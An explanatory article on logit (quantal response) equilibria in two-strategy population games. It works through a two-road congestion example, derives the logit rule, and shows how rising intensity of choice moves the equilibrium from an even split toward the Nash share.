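# Logit equilibria in two-strategy population games and the effect of the intensity of choice

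## What are a two-strategy population game and the logit choice rule?

A population game models a large number of people who each choose one of a few options, where the value of an option depends on how many others choose it. For example, commuters might choose between two roads that slow down as they fill. The classical prediction is that the commuters reach a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could save time by switching roads. This prediction depends on the strong assumption that people take the better option however small its advantage. Under the logit choice rule, people favour the better option, and the larger its advantage, the more likely they are to choose it, but some still take the worse one. A population that follows this rule generally settles, if it settles at all, at a logit equilibrium that differs from the Nash equilibrium. The distance between the two depends largely on the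 intensity of choice, which measures how sharply people respond to differences in payoff.

### One population, two roads

The players of a population game (here, the drivers) form a continuum, which means there are so many of them that each makes up a negligible part of the whole. A driver who changes road therefore doesn't change the congestion on either road, and can treat the travel times as fixed when choosing. Random choices also average out, so if every driver takes the first road with probability 0.3, then 30% of the traffic takes it, with no sampling error. As Cianfanelli and Como (2023) point out in *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games*, the games are also anonymous, meaning that a player's reward depends on the player's own action and on how many people take each action, not on who those people are.

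With two options, or strategies, a single number x, the share of the population that uses the first strategy, describes the behaviour of the whole population, because the remaining share, 1 − x, uses the second. *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function* (Gavin, Cao and Paarporn, 2024) calls x the population state.

Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2023), in *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics*, work with about the simplest game of this sort. Total traffic N divides between two roads, and the cost of using a road is proportional to the traffic on it. The two coefficients of proportionality add up to one, which is only a choice of units. Suppose that the first road is narrow and has the coefficient 0.8, while the second is wide and has 0.2:

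cost of the first road = 0.8Nx

cost of the second road = 0.2N(1 − x)

To put numbers on this, let N be 50 (thousand cars) and let cost be minutes of delay. If everybody crowded onto the narrow road, each driver would lose 40 minutes. On the wide road the same crowd would lose 10 minutes each. What matters for the choice is the difference between the two costs:

0.8Nx − 0.2N(1 − x) = N(x − 0.2)

So the cost gap is N(x − b), with b = 0.2. It is negative when less than a fifth of the traffic uses the narrow road, which is then quicker, and positive when more than a fifth does.

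A Nash equilibrium is a population state in which no driver can lower their own cost by switching roads while the others stay put. The transport literature calls this a Wardrop equilibrium. Here the two roads must have equal costs, so x = b = 0.2, and with 50 thousand cars the cost of each road is 8 minutes. This is the only equilibrium. If nobody used the narrow road, it would have no delay, and any driver on the wide road would gain by switching to it. If more than a fifth of drivers used the narrow road, those drivers would gain by leaving it. The equilibrium determines the share of drivers on each road, but not which drivers take which road.

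The Nash share does not depend on N, because doubling the traffic doubles both costs and leaves them equal at the same split. Bielawski and colleagues count this as an advantage of proportional costs, and say their analysis also applies to costs with a constant term. With a constant term, however, the Nash share may depend on N. A constant delay common to both roads cancels out when the two costs are compared, but a constant delay of F minutes on the narrow road alone lowers the equilibrium share from b to b − F/N. When N is 50, for example, five extra minutes at a level crossing would lower it from 0.2 to 0.1.

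### Three kinds of game

Other two-strategy games can be quite different from the road example. They can be classified by the payoff gap, which is the payoff of the first strategy minus the payoff of the second (for roads, payoff is cost with a minus sign). When payoffs are linear in x, the gap is too, so its signs at x = 0 and x = 1 determine the type of game. Gavin and colleagues model this as a game of random encounters, in which each player meets another from the same population and a two-by-two table gives the payoffs. The two roads fit this format, with a payoff of −0.8N when two users of the narrow road meet, −0.2N when two users of the wide road meet, and zero otherwise.

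For the roads, the payoff gap is 0.2N at x = 0 and −0.8N at x = 1, so the first strategy has the higher payoff when nobody uses it and the lower payoff when everybody does. This is a congestion game, in which each option gets worse as more people use it. With two options, it is also an anti-coordination game, since people do best by avoiding what the others do. The line crosses zero only at b, which is the only Nash equilibrium.

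Reversing both signs gives a coordination game, in which each option gets better as more people use it, as with rival messaging apps. Cianfanelli and Como give an example in which the first action has payoff x and the second has payoff γ(1 − x), where γ is a positive constant. With γ = 0.25, the payoffs are equal at x = 0.2, the same interior share as in the road example, but here the first action has the higher payoff above 0.2, and its advantage grows as x rises. The game has three Nash equilibria: the whole population on the first action, the whole population on the second, and the split at 0.2. The two uniform states are equilibria because anyone who deviated alone would get a payoff of zero.

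If the payoff gap has the same sign at both ends, one strategy dominates: it gives a higher payoff whatever the others do. The road example becomes such a game if a detour adds 12 minutes to the narrow road. With N = 50, the narrow road then takes 50x + 2 minutes longer than the wide road, which is positive for every x. Even when empty, the narrow road takes 12 minutes, while the wide road takes 10 with everybody on it. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore x = 0. Gavin and colleagues arrive at four types of game because they separate these games by which strategy dominates, and they classify those in which the second strategy dominates as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

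### The logit choice rule

A Nash equilibrium is a resting point, and its definition doesn't specify how drivers choose when the costs differ. The simplest assumption is that they all take the lower-cost road, which economists call a best response. The share choosing the narrow road then drops from 1 to 0 as x rises past 0.2. Real drivers probably don't all choose alike or respond so exactly to differences in cost.

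Random utility theory smooths out the jump by giving each driver private reasons. A driver compares payoff plus a random shock on each road and takes whichever total is higher. The shock may stand for a genuine taste, such as a bakery on the way, or for a misjudgement of the delay. For the logit rule the shocks must be independent across roads and drivers and must follow the Gumbel, or extreme value, distribution. The probability that such a shock is at most e is

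exp(−exp(−λe))

up to a constant that shifts every shock equally and so has no effect on the choice. The parameter λ is the driver's individual intensity of choice. It fixes how widely the shocks scatter: the larger λ is, the smaller they are.

The rule follows in a few lines. Let d be the payoff of the first road minus that of the second. A driver whose shock on the first road is e chooses that road if the shock on the second is below e + d, which has probability exp(−exp(−λ(e + d))). It remains to average this over all values of e. Write t for exp(−λe). As e runs over the Gumbel distribution, t has density exp(−t) on the positive numbers, and the average becomes the integral of exp(−t) · exp(−t · exp(−λd)) from zero to infinity. That integral equals

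1/(1 + exp(−λd))

which is the same as exp(λ × payoff of the first road) divided by the sum of the two such exponentials. With more than two options the pattern holds, and people choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of λ times its payoff. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) credits the result to a 1973 paper by the economist Daniel McFadden, who recalled in ACCESS Magazine that he had drawn on work in psychology by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce.

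Gumbel shocks are used partly for convenience, since normal shocks give no such simple formula, and partly for a theoretical reason. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, consider all rules under which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to some smooth increasing function of its own payoff. They prove that the logit rule is the only one of these that additive random shocks can produce. With two options, this is because additive shocks make the choice depend only on the difference between payoffs, and the exponential is the function for which the ratio of two values depends only on the difference between their arguments.

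A quite different story leads to the same formula. Suppose that a driver has no private shocks and instead picks a probability y of taking the first road, but finds it costly to be decisive. The driver maximises the expected payoff minus a cost of

(1/λ) × [y log y + (1 − y) log(1 − y)]

The bracketed expression is the negative of the entropy of the choice, a standard measure of its randomness. The expression is lowest when the driver is equally likely to take either road and highest when the driver is certain to take one of them. At the best y, a small increase in the probability of taking the first road raises the payoff and the penalty by the same amount, so d = (1/λ) log(y/(1 − y)). Solving for y gives 1/(1 + exp(−λd)) again. *Penalty-regulated dynamics and robust learning procedures in games* (2013) uses the term "control cost" for penalties of this kind.

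Hofbauer and Sandholm show that both interpretations apply to many choice rules besides logit. For any sufficiently smooth distribution of shocks, some deterministic cost function yields the same choice probabilities. The converse fails, since with four or more options there are cost functions that no distribution of shocks can match. In the two-road example, we can't tell from how often drivers choose each road whether they have varied tastes or find it hard to choose precisely, because the logit rule is consistent with both.

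Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, list other names for the logit rule, including softmax, Boltzmann distribution and Gibbs map, and trace its first appearance to Luce. They also note that adding the same amount to every payoff changes nothing. A delay common to both roads therefore has no effect on the logit rule, just as it had none on the Nash equilibrium. Multiplying every payoff by the same number does change the choices, and traffic enters the model through this scaling.

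### Intensity of choice

On the roads, d is the cost gap with a minus sign, −N(x − b). Put this into the formula, and the share of drivers who choose the narrow road when the current state is x becomes

1/(1 + exp(a(x − b))), with a = λN

Bielawski and colleagues call the parameter *a* the population intensity of choice. In their full model, drivers also remember past costs, and the model reduces to this formula when drivers consider only the latest costs.

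Suppose traffic is split evenly (x = 0.5) and N = 50. The narrow road then takes 20 minutes and the wide road 5, a gap of 15 minutes. How drivers respond to that gap depends heavily on the intensity λ. The second column of the table below converts λ into minutes by giving the standard deviation of a Gumbel shock, which is about 1.28/λ.

| λ (per minute) | Standard deviation of a shock (minutes) | a = λN | Odds of choosing the wide road | Share choosing the narrow road |
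|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 64 | 1 | 1.35 to 1 | 42.6% |
| 0.1 | 12.8 | 5 | 4.5 to 1 | 18.2% |
| 0.4 | 3.2 | 20 | 403 to 1 | 0.25% |

In the first row, the private shocks are much larger than the 15 minutes at stake, so the drivers split almost evenly. In the last row, hardly anyone accepts the delay. At a = 0, the split would be even whatever the delays, and as a grows without limit, the rule approaches the best response. Between these extremes, larger mistakes are less likely than smaller ones. At λ = 0.1, for example, each extra minute of delay multiplies the odds against a road by about 1.1. In a model where people err at a fixed rate, the likelihood of a mistake doesn't depend on its size.

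The value of a depends on the traffic N because N scales the gap. If traffic doubles to 100 thousand cars while λ stays at 0.1, an even split leaves the narrow road 30 minutes slower, a rises from 5 to 10, and the share choosing that road falls from 18.2% to 4.7%. The drivers are as careful as before but have more to lose. A fee that doubled the cost of every minute lost would also double a. This assumes that the private shocks stay the same size. If drivers misjudged long delays by proportionally more minutes, λ would fall as N rose, and a could stay the same.

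Because λ is a rate per unit of cost, its value changes with the unit, so 0.1 per minute equals 0.0017 per second. The product a is a pure number and does not change. For other games with linear payoffs, the steepness of the payoff gap replaces N. Two studies that report the same λ may therefore describe populations with very different a, and a population's response to a given state depends only on a and b. Notation also varies. Hofbauer and Sandholm use a noise level that is the inverse of λ, while Gavin and colleagues write β for λ and call it the rationality level.

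*Integrating economic and psychological insights in binary choice models with social interactions* traces the phrase "intensity of choice" to discrete choice theory, citing McFadden (1974) and Manski and McFadden (1981). Brock and Hommes (1997), in *A Rational Route to Randomness*, used it in a model of a market where producers choose between two ways of forecasting prices. One forecast is perfect but costs money, and the other is free and uses the last price. The logit rule sets the share of producers using each forecast. Hommes (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, describes the intensity of choice in this model as a measure of how fast producers switch between the two. Brock and Hommes found that a high intensity could make such a market chaotic, so responding more sharply to payoffs does not necessarily bring a population closer to equilibrium.

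In the road example, both roads give drivers the same payoff at the Nash share of 0.2. Drivers who follow the logit rule then split half and half for any value of a, so the share does not stay at 0.2.

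## What is a logit equilibrium, and how does it differ from a Nash equilibrium?

A logit equilibrium is a population state that the logit choice rule reproduces. Suppose a share x of drivers took the narrow road yesterday, and today everybody applies the rule to yesterday's delays. In a logit equilibrium, a share x takes the narrow road again. For the two roads the condition is

x = 1/(1 + exp(a(x − b)))

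The Nash share of 0.2 fails this test, because half the drivers then choose the narrow road and its delay rises from 8 minutes to 20. An even split also fails unless a is zero. At a = 5, it leads 18.2% of drivers to choose the narrow road.

Some state in between must satisfy the condition, because the right-hand side falls smoothly as x rises. At a = 5 it falls from 73% at x = 0 to 1.8% at x = 1, while the left-hand side rises from 0 to 1, so the two sides are equal exactly once. Solving numerically gives x = 0.336. The narrow road then takes 13.4 minutes and the wide road 6.6. With λ = 0.1 per minute, this 6.8-minute gap gives odds of exp(0.68), or 1.98 to 1, in favour of the wide road. These odds correspond to a split of 66.4% to 33.6%, the same split that produced the gap.

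### Noisy choices and correct beliefs

The logit equilibrium is a special case of the quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995). "Quantal" is a statistical term for a choice among separate options. In *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (2018), Goeree, Holt and Palfrey trace the idea to psychologists such as Thurstone and Luce, whose work drew on experiments in which people judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. People seldom erred when the difference was large, and came close to guessing when it was small. In a game, players compare expected payoffs instead, but these payoffs depend on what everyone else chooses.

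In a quantal response equilibrium, the players' choice probabilities determine the expected payoff of every strategy, and a noisy response function, such as the logit rule, turns those payoffs back into the same probabilities. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that at least one such equilibrium always exists. Goeree and colleagues call the noisy responses "better responses". A Nash equilibrium satisfies the same condition with best responses instead.

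The players therefore make imperfect choices based on correct predictions. A driver in the example expects the narrow road to take 13.4 minutes, and it does. If drivers instead believed that everyone else would split in the Nash proportions, they would expect 8 minutes on either road, so half of them would take the narrow one and spend 20 minutes on it. They would be unlikely to keep that belief after a week of commuting, so the assumption of correct beliefs is easier to defend for a daily commute than for a game played once.

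The gap between the two equilibria also depends on errors being rarer when they add more delay. Suppose that a tenth of drivers chose by tossing a coin, whatever the delays, and the rest always took the quicker road. The coin-tossers would put 5% of the traffic on the narrow road, and the other drivers would join them until the road carried 20% and the delays were equal. This is the Nash share, so the coin-tossers' errors would not change the equilibrium. Under the logit rule, nobody responds sharply enough to a small difference in delay to offset other drivers' errors in this way.

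Goeree and colleagues also work through another response function, Luce's ratio rule, in which the probability of choosing an option equals its payoff divided by the sum of all payoffs. In their example, a congested location pays V − p, where p is the probability that people go there, and an uncongested location pays 0.5. With V = 5/3, the ratio rule gives an equilibrium at p = 2/3, where the congested location pays 1 and so attracts twice as many people as the other. In the Nash equilibrium, everybody goes to the congested location, since it pays at least 2/3 even when full. Adding 1 to every payoff lowers the ratio-rule equilibrium from 67% to 58%, even though the payoff difference between the locations at any given p is unchanged. Under the logit rule, adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change the equilibrium, and payoffs can be negative, which the ratio rule doesn't allow.

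The predictions depend heavily on the choice of response function. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that with freely chosen shocks a quantal response equilibrium can match any mixture of choices in any finite game, even if the shocks average zero and are independent across options. In the two-road example, suppose the shock on the wide road is always zero, while the shock on the narrow road is worth 25 minutes to 60% of drivers and minus 37.5 minutes to the rest, which averages zero. Then 60% of drivers take the narrow road, although it takes 24 minutes and the wide road takes 4.

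Logit rules this out because the shocks on both roads come from the same distribution, so the quicker road must attract more than half the drivers. But Haile and colleagues caution that logit may exclude little in a symmetric game with two strategies. On the two roads, any share between 0.2 and 0.5 is a logit equilibrium for some value of a, so we can use one observed share in that range to estimate a but not to test the theory.

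### Comparison with Nash equilibrium

In a logit equilibrium, every option has some users, however bad it is. With the 12-minute detour, no drivers take the narrow road in the Nash equilibrium. In the logit equilibrium at a = 5, 21.7% of drivers take it and lose 20.7 minutes each, while those on the wide road lose 7.8 minutes.

Options in use can also have different payoffs in a logit equilibrium, whereas in a Nash equilibrium their payoffs must be equal. Drivers split unevenly between the roads only if the delays differ. In the original example, this raises the average delay from 8 minutes to 8.9. Whether the extra 0.9 minutes is a loss depends on what the shocks represent. If drivers misjudge the delays, they waste the time, but if they take the narrow road for its bakery, they get something in return.

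Multiplying every payoff by the same number changes the logit equilibrium but not the Nash equilibrium. For example, doubling the traffic raises a from 5 to 10 and lowers the logit share of the narrow road from 33.6% to 29.0%, while the Nash share stays at 20%.

Logit equilibrium is not a refinement of Nash equilibrium (a stricter test that only some Nash equilibria pass). *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) contrasts quantal response equilibrium with the well-known refinements of Selten and Myerson. Those refinements assume that players occasionally "tremble" and pick the wrong strategy, but they let the probability of a tremble go to zero. Quantal response equilibrium keeps the noise, so its prediction is usually not a Nash equilibrium.

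A logit equilibrium can be very far from a Nash equilibrium. Goeree and colleagues cite the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim a sum of money. Both receive the lower of the two claims, with a bonus for the player who made it and a penalty for the other. The Nash equilibrium is the lowest possible claim, since each player gains by slightly undercutting the other. But for some sizes of the bonus, nearly all claims in the logit equilibrium are close to the maximum. Noise in one player's claims makes higher claims more attractive to the other, so the deviations reinforce each other. In the two-road example, deviations dampen each other because drivers who stray onto the narrow road slow it down and put others off. The narrow road's share therefore settles at 34% rather than the 50% that the logit rule gives at the Nash share.

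Cianfanelli and Como state that in population games, any limit of logit equilibria as the noise goes to zero is a Nash equilibrium. Some Nash equilibria, however, may not be limits of logit equilibria. Suppose an app gives each user a payoff equal to the share of people who use it, while nonusers get zero. A population without users is in a Nash equilibrium, because a person who joined alone would gain nothing. That person would also lose nothing, so under the logit rule half the population joins. In this game, at least half the population uses the app in every logit equilibrium, whatever the intensity of choice, and the only possible limit is the state in which everybody uses it.

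McKelvey and Palfrey also found that the logit form selects one Nash equilibrium in almost every game. To find it, one starts from the even split at zero intensity and follows the logit equilibrium continuously as the intensity rises. In the coordination game with payoffs x and 0.25(1 − x), this path leads to the whole population playing the first action. The other two Nash equilibria, at 0 and 0.2, also have logit equilibria close to them when the intensity is high, but the path does not reach them.

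### Virtual payoffs

Although a logit equilibrium is generally not a Nash equilibrium of the game that people play, it is exactly a Nash equilibrium of a related game with altered payoffs. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2005), in *Evolution in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, call these virtual payoffs. For the logit rule, Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, gives them explicitly. The virtual payoff of an option is its real payoff plus

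−(1/λ) × ln(share of the population using the option)

The logarithm of a share is negative, so this term is a bonus, and it grows as the option loses users. On the roads it reduces the cost, and the virtual costs are equal when

0.8Nx + (1/λ) ln x = 0.2N(1 − x) + (1/λ) ln(1 − x)

Collecting the terms and multiplying by λ gives a(x − b) = ln((1 − x)/x), another form of the equilibrium condition. In the example, 1/λ is 10 minutes, and the bonus is 10.9 minutes on the narrow road and 4.1 on the wide one. Subtracting these from the real delays of 13.4 and 6.6 minutes leaves a virtual delay of 2.5 minutes on each road. The bonus on an empty road would be infinite, so no road is ever empty in a logit equilibrium.

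If drivers have private tastes with Gumbel shocks, a road's bonus equals the average shock among the drivers who take it, apart from a constant that is the same for both roads. When few people take the narrow road, those who do must like it a great deal. In the control-cost story, the same term reflects the cost of making the choice probabilities more uneven. Osawa mentions a third reading from spatial economics, in which the term represents real crowding where people live. We therefore can't tell from the population shares alone whether drivers are noisy or are perfectly precise and face an additional crowding cost of this form.

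Hofbauer and Sandholm's result also applies beyond logit. For any sufficiently smooth distribution of shocks that can take all values, strategies have equal virtual payoffs in equilibrium, and the bonus in these payoffs depends on the shock distribution.

Congestion games have a further property that helps to locate the equilibrium. They have a potential, a single function whose slopes give the payoffs. On the roads, one can construct it by adding up the areas under the two cost curves, and its lowest point is the Nash share. Hofbauer and Sandholm combine the potential with the control cost, and prove that the equilibria with noise are the points where the combined function is flat. For the two roads and the logit rule, after multiplication by λ, this function is

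(k/2)((1 − b)x² + b(1 − x)²) + x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)

Here k is the effective intensity, which together with b determines the equilibrium. If drivers respond only to the latest delays, k equals a. The slope of the function is k(x − b) + ln(x/(1 − x)), and setting it to zero gives the equilibrium condition again.

The first part of the function measures congestion and is lowest at b. The second part is the negative entropy and is lowest at an even split. The table gives both for k = 5 and b = 0.2.

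| State x | Congestion part | Entropy part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (Nash) | 0.400 | −0.500 | −0.100 |
| 0.336 (logit) | 0.446 | −0.638 | −0.192 |
| 0.5 (even split) | 0.625 | −0.693 | −0.068 |

Moving from the Nash share to 0.336 adds a little congestion and much more entropy. Beyond that point, the extra congestion outweighs the extra entropy. The function curves upwards everywhere, so its only flat point is its minimum. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that the equilibrium is unique for every congestion game with increasing costs and every shock distribution their theorem covers. In a coordination game, the first part of the function has the opposite sign, and the function can have several flat points.

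### Stochastic user equilibrium

Transport researchers had the same idea 18 years before McKelvey and Palfrey. They wanted to predict the traffic on each road of a city, but they could not realistically assume that every motorist knew the exact travel times. Sheffi (1985), in *Urban Transportation Networks*, credits the concept of stochastic user equilibrium to his 1977 paper with Carlos Daganzo. Each motorist's perceived travel time is the true average time plus a random error, and in equilibrium no motorist can reduce their perceived time by changing route. If the errors are zero, this becomes the Wardrop equilibrium.

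Sheffi gives an example with two routes and four units of traffic. The first route takes 1 + 2f minutes when f units use it, and the second takes 2 + f minutes. In the Wardrop equilibrium, 1.67 units use the first route and both routes take 4.33 minutes. With logit choice and λ = 1, 1.75 units use the first route, and the times are 4.50 and 4.25 minutes. The cost gap is 12(x − 5/12), so b is 0.417, a is 12, and the logit equilibrium share is 0.438.

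In 1980 Fisk found that one can compute the logit version of this equilibrium by minimising the areas under the cost curves plus an entropy term, which is 1/λ times the sum of each flow multiplied by its logarithm. For the two roads, with flows Nx and N(1 − x), the minimised function is the one with k given above, up to a constant factor and an added constant. Fisk's formula preceded the perturbed potential of Hofbauer and Sandholm by 25 years, though their version also covers other shocks and other potential games.

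Daganzo and Sheffi preferred normally distributed errors. The logit rule treats two routes as unrelated even if they share most of their length, so it assigns too much traffic to overlapping routes. This is a serious defect in a city network but does not arise with two separate roads. Sheffi also recommends the simpler Wardrop model for heavily congested networks, where the two equilibria nearly coincide. They also nearly coincide in the road example when traffic is heavy, because a rises with the amount of traffic.

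The names differ mainly in scope. McKelvey and Palfrey defined quantal response equilibrium for games with a finite number of players and allowed many kinds of noise. Hofbauer and Sandholm use "perturbed equilibrium" for the corresponding concept in population games. Stochastic user equilibrium is the version for traffic networks. Logit equilibrium is the case with independent Gumbel shocks, which Osawa calls by far the most common form of quantal response equilibrium.

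In *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players*, Dupont, Petit and Séguret (2026) model players who each see their own cost shocks before choosing. An equilibrium specifies what a player does for every possible set of shocks, and they prove that almost every player then chooses one option without randomising. With Gumbel shocks, the resulting choice probabilities are exactly those of a logit quantal response equilibrium for a continuum of players. On the two roads at a = 5, a driver takes the narrow road if the shocks favour it by more than 6.8 minutes, which is true for 33.6% of drivers. Drivers' choices look random only to an observer who can't see the shocks. Haile and colleagues similarly note that in finite games, if the shocks are real payoffs that only the player knows, a quantal response equilibrium is an ordinary equilibrium among rational players with private information.

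Dupont and colleagues distinguish their concept from stochastic user equilibrium, which is traditionally defined for routes through a network. But for identical drivers on two parallel roads, the logit versions of both concepts give the same equation for x. The model of Dupont and colleagues also covers players who contribute unequally to congestion, such as electric cars that need different amounts of energy from the same charging stations. These games generally have no potential, so they cannot use a minimisation like Fisk's, and use a fixed-point argument to prove that an equilibrium exists at every positive noise level. The equilibrium is unique if the cost of each option depends on a few totals, such as the energy that its users need, and never falls as these totals rise.

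## How does the equilibrium move as the intensity of choice rises?

As drivers respond more sharply to delays, the logit equilibrium moves steadily from an even split towards the Nash share, and it never passes it. On the two roads, the narrow road's share falls from 50% towards 20%. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games*, prove this for two options whose costs are proportional to their use. The result is Proposition 4.5 in that preprint and Proposition IV.2 in the version that Bielawski and colleagues published in 2023. The proof needs only the equilibrium condition

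k(x − b) = ln((1 − x)/x)

Both sides are log odds, the logarithm of the odds that a driver takes the wide road. The effective intensity k equals a, or a/σ if drivers add up past delays and forget a share σ of the total each day. The proofs are the same in both cases.

### There is exactly one equilibrium

As x rises from 0 to 1, the left side increases linearly from −kb to k(1 − b), while the right side falls from plus infinity to minus infinity. The two sides are therefore equal at exactly one x, so each pair of k and b has one equilibrium. The left side minus the right side grows at the rate k + 1/(x(1 − x)), which is at least k + 4 because x(1 − x) is at most 1/4.

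Bielawski and colleagues instead describe the population by the rescaled log odds y = (1/a) ln((1 − x)/x) and write tomorrow's y as a function of today's. The slope of this function is below one everywhere, so its graph meets the diagonal, where tomorrow's state equals today's, at most once.

A common way to prove uniqueness is to show that the response is a contraction, meaning it brings any two states closer together. On the two roads, this method works only when a is below 4, because the slope of the logit response reaches −a/4 at the Nash share, so it doesn't cover a = 5. *Discrete Choice under Congestion* (2026) proves uniqueness without any such limit. In its argument, applied to the two roads, if 30% and 40% on the narrow road were both equilibria, some drivers would take the wide road in the 30% state and the narrow road in the 40% state. But the narrow road is slower and the wide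 road quicker in the 40% state, so no driver has a reason to change in that direction, whatever their private shocks.

This argument works without the Gumbel distribution or even smooth costs. For example, a road may flow freely until it reaches its capacity, and congestion may bother some drivers much more than others. The theorem in *Discrete Choice under Congestion* requires only that an option never becomes more attractive relative to the others as it gains users, and that the population's total choices vary continuously with the state.

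### It lies between one half and the Nash share

When b is below one half, as on the two roads, the equilibrium share of drivers on the narrow road lies strictly between b and one half. If half of the drivers or more took that road, the left side of the condition would be positive and the right side would be zero or negative, so the two could not be equal. They could not be equal at a share of b or less either, because the left side would be zero or negative and the right side would be positive.

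In equilibrium, the narrow road carries more than a fifth of the traffic but no more than half. With a fifth or less, it would be at least as quick as the wide road, and with more than half, it would be slower.

If b is above one half, swapping the names of the roads gives a game with b below one half, so the equilibrium again lies between one half and b. With b = 0.8 and k = 5, the equilibrium is 0.664, which is one minus 0.336, the equilibrium for b = 0.2 at the same k.

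These sign comparisons use only two properties of the logit rule, that people split evenly when the options pay the same and that they favour the better option otherwise. Goeree and colleagues point out that both hold whenever the shocks on the two options are independent and have the same distribution. Their example is the "battle of the sexes", in which two players earn something only if they choose differently, with 6 going to the player who insists and 2 to the player who gives way. If each player gives way with probability x, giving way pays 2 − 8x more than insisting. This gap is zero at b = 0.25, so any equilibrium in which both players behave alike lies between 0.25 and 0.5, whether the shocks are Gumbel or normal. With Gumbel shocks and λ = 0.4, the effective intensity is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, and the equilibrium is 0.39.

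Goeree and colleagues also draw the condition as a straight line and an S-shaped curve. The line shows the payoff gap at each x, and the curve shows how large the gap would have to be for noisy players to choose the option with probability x. The curve always passes through the point where the gap is zero and x is one half. A higher λ makes the curve steeper around that point but does not move the line, so the point where they cross moves along the line from one half towards b.

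### It moves in one direction

The derivative of x with respect to k confirms what the drawing suggests. Differentiating the left side of the condition gives (x − b) + k · dx/dk. Differentiating the right side gives −(dx/dk)/(x(1 − x)). Setting them equal and collecting terms gives

dx/dk = −(x − b)/(k + 1/(x(1 − x)))

The denominator is always positive. When b is below one half, the equilibrium lies above b, so the derivative is negative and the share falls as k rises. When b is above one half, the equilibrium lies below b and the share rises. In both cases the equilibrium share moves towards the Nash share and never reverses direction.

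The formula also gives how fast the equilibrium moves as k rises. In the two-road game, the narrow road's share falls at a rate of 7.5 percentage points per unit of k when k is near zero, 1.4 points at k = 5, and less than 0.01 points at k = 132.

Congestion slows the movement. Suppose k is 5 and drivers become slightly more sensitive to delays. If the delays stayed the same, the narrow road would lose 3.0 points of its drivers per unit of k. But as drivers leave, the narrow road gets quicker and some of them return, which reduces the rate to 1.4 points. The k in the denominator represents this feedback.

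The two limits follow from the location of the equilibrium. For b below one half, x lies between b and one half, so the right side of the condition lies between zero and ln((1 − b)/b). On the two roads this upper bound is ln 4, or 1.386. Dividing by k gives

0 < x − b < (1/k) ln((1 − b)/b)

The distance from the Nash share therefore shrinks to zero as k grows without limit, though it is positive for every finite k. As k falls to zero, the left side of the condition tends to zero because it is less than k(1/2 − b). The log odds therefore tend to zero, and x tends to one half.

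### Solving for k instead of x

Ordinary algebra can't solve the condition for x, but solving it for k takes one step:

k = ln((1 − x)/x)/(x − b)

It is therefore easier to choose a share first and then calculate the intensity that produces it, as in the table for b = 0.2 and N = 50 (thousand cars). The last column gives the standard deviation of a driver's private shock on each road, assuming that drivers respond only to the latest delays.

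| Narrow road's share x | Extra delay on the narrow road (minutes) | Odds of choosing the wide road | k | Standard deviation of a shock (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 12.5 | 1.22 to 1 | 0.80 | 80 |
| 0.40 | 10 | 1.50 to 1 | 2.03 | 32 |
| 0.30 | 5 | 2.33 to 1 | 8.47 | 7.6 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.00 to 1 | 22.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.21 | 0.5 | 3.76 to 1 | 132.5 | 0.5 |

The formula for k also gives a second proof of the whole result. As x rises from b to one half, the numerator falls to zero and the denominator grows, so k falls continuously from infinity to zero. Each positive k therefore corresponds to exactly one share in this range, and a larger k corresponds to a share closer to b.

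Finding the equilibrium share for a given k requires a numerical search. Goeree and colleagues suggest a spreadsheet with closely spaced values of x in one column and the logit response to each in the next. The equilibrium is in the row where the two columns agree. Because the equilibrium lies between 0.2 and 0.5, repeatedly halving that interval is faster. For k = 5, the left side of the condition is 0.75 at the midpoint, 0.35, and the right side is 0.62. The left side is larger, so the equilibrium is below 0.35. At the next midpoint, 0.275, the left side is 0.375 and the right side is 0.97, so the equilibrium is above 0.275. After twenty halvings, the remaining interval is less than a millionth wide.

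### Approximations for small and large k

When k is small, x is close to one half. The curve ln((1 − x)/x) has slope −4 there, so it is approximately 4(1/2 − x). On the left side of the condition, x − b is approximately 1/2 − b. Equating the two gives

x ≈ 1/2 − (k/4)(1/2 − b)

When k is large, x is close to b, and the right side is approximately ln((1 − b)/b). Dividing by k gives

x ≈ b + (1/k) ln((1 − b)/b)

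On the two roads, these approximations are 0.5 − 0.075k and 0.2 + 1.386/k. A third one comes from using 4(1/2 − x) on the right side but leaving the left side as it is. Solving for x then gives

x ≈ (4 × 1/2 + k × b)/(4 + k)

This is a weighted average of one half and the Nash share, with weights 4 and k. The next table compares all three with the exact shares.

| k | Exact x | Small-k approximation | Large-k approximation | Weighted average |
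|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.440 | above 1 | 0.450 |
| 2.03 | 0.40 | 0.348 | 0.884 | 0.399 |
| 8.47 | 0.30 | below 0 | 0.364 | 0.296 |
| 22.0 | 0.25 | below 0 | 0.263 | 0.246 |
| 132.5 | 0.21 | below 0 | 0.210 | 0.209 |

The small-k approximation is already five percentage points too low at k = 2. The large-k approximation is still more than one point too high at k = 22, because it omits the fall in the log odds as x moves away from b. Including this fall changes the k in the denominator to k + 1/(b(1 − b)). On the two roads this is k + 6.25, so the uncorrected formula is reliable only when k is much larger than 6.25. The corrected formula gives 0.294 at k = 8.47 and 0.249 at k = 22.

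For b below one half, the small-k approximation is always a lower bound on the exact share, and the large-k approximation is always an upper bound. The lower bound holds because the log-odds curve lies above its tangent at one half. The upper bound is the same inequality that gave the Nash limit.

The weighted average is within half a percentage point of every exact share in the table. Its relative accuracy is lower very close to the Nash share, where it gives a distance from that share of about 1.2/k instead of 1.386/k. This error is larger when b is closer to zero.

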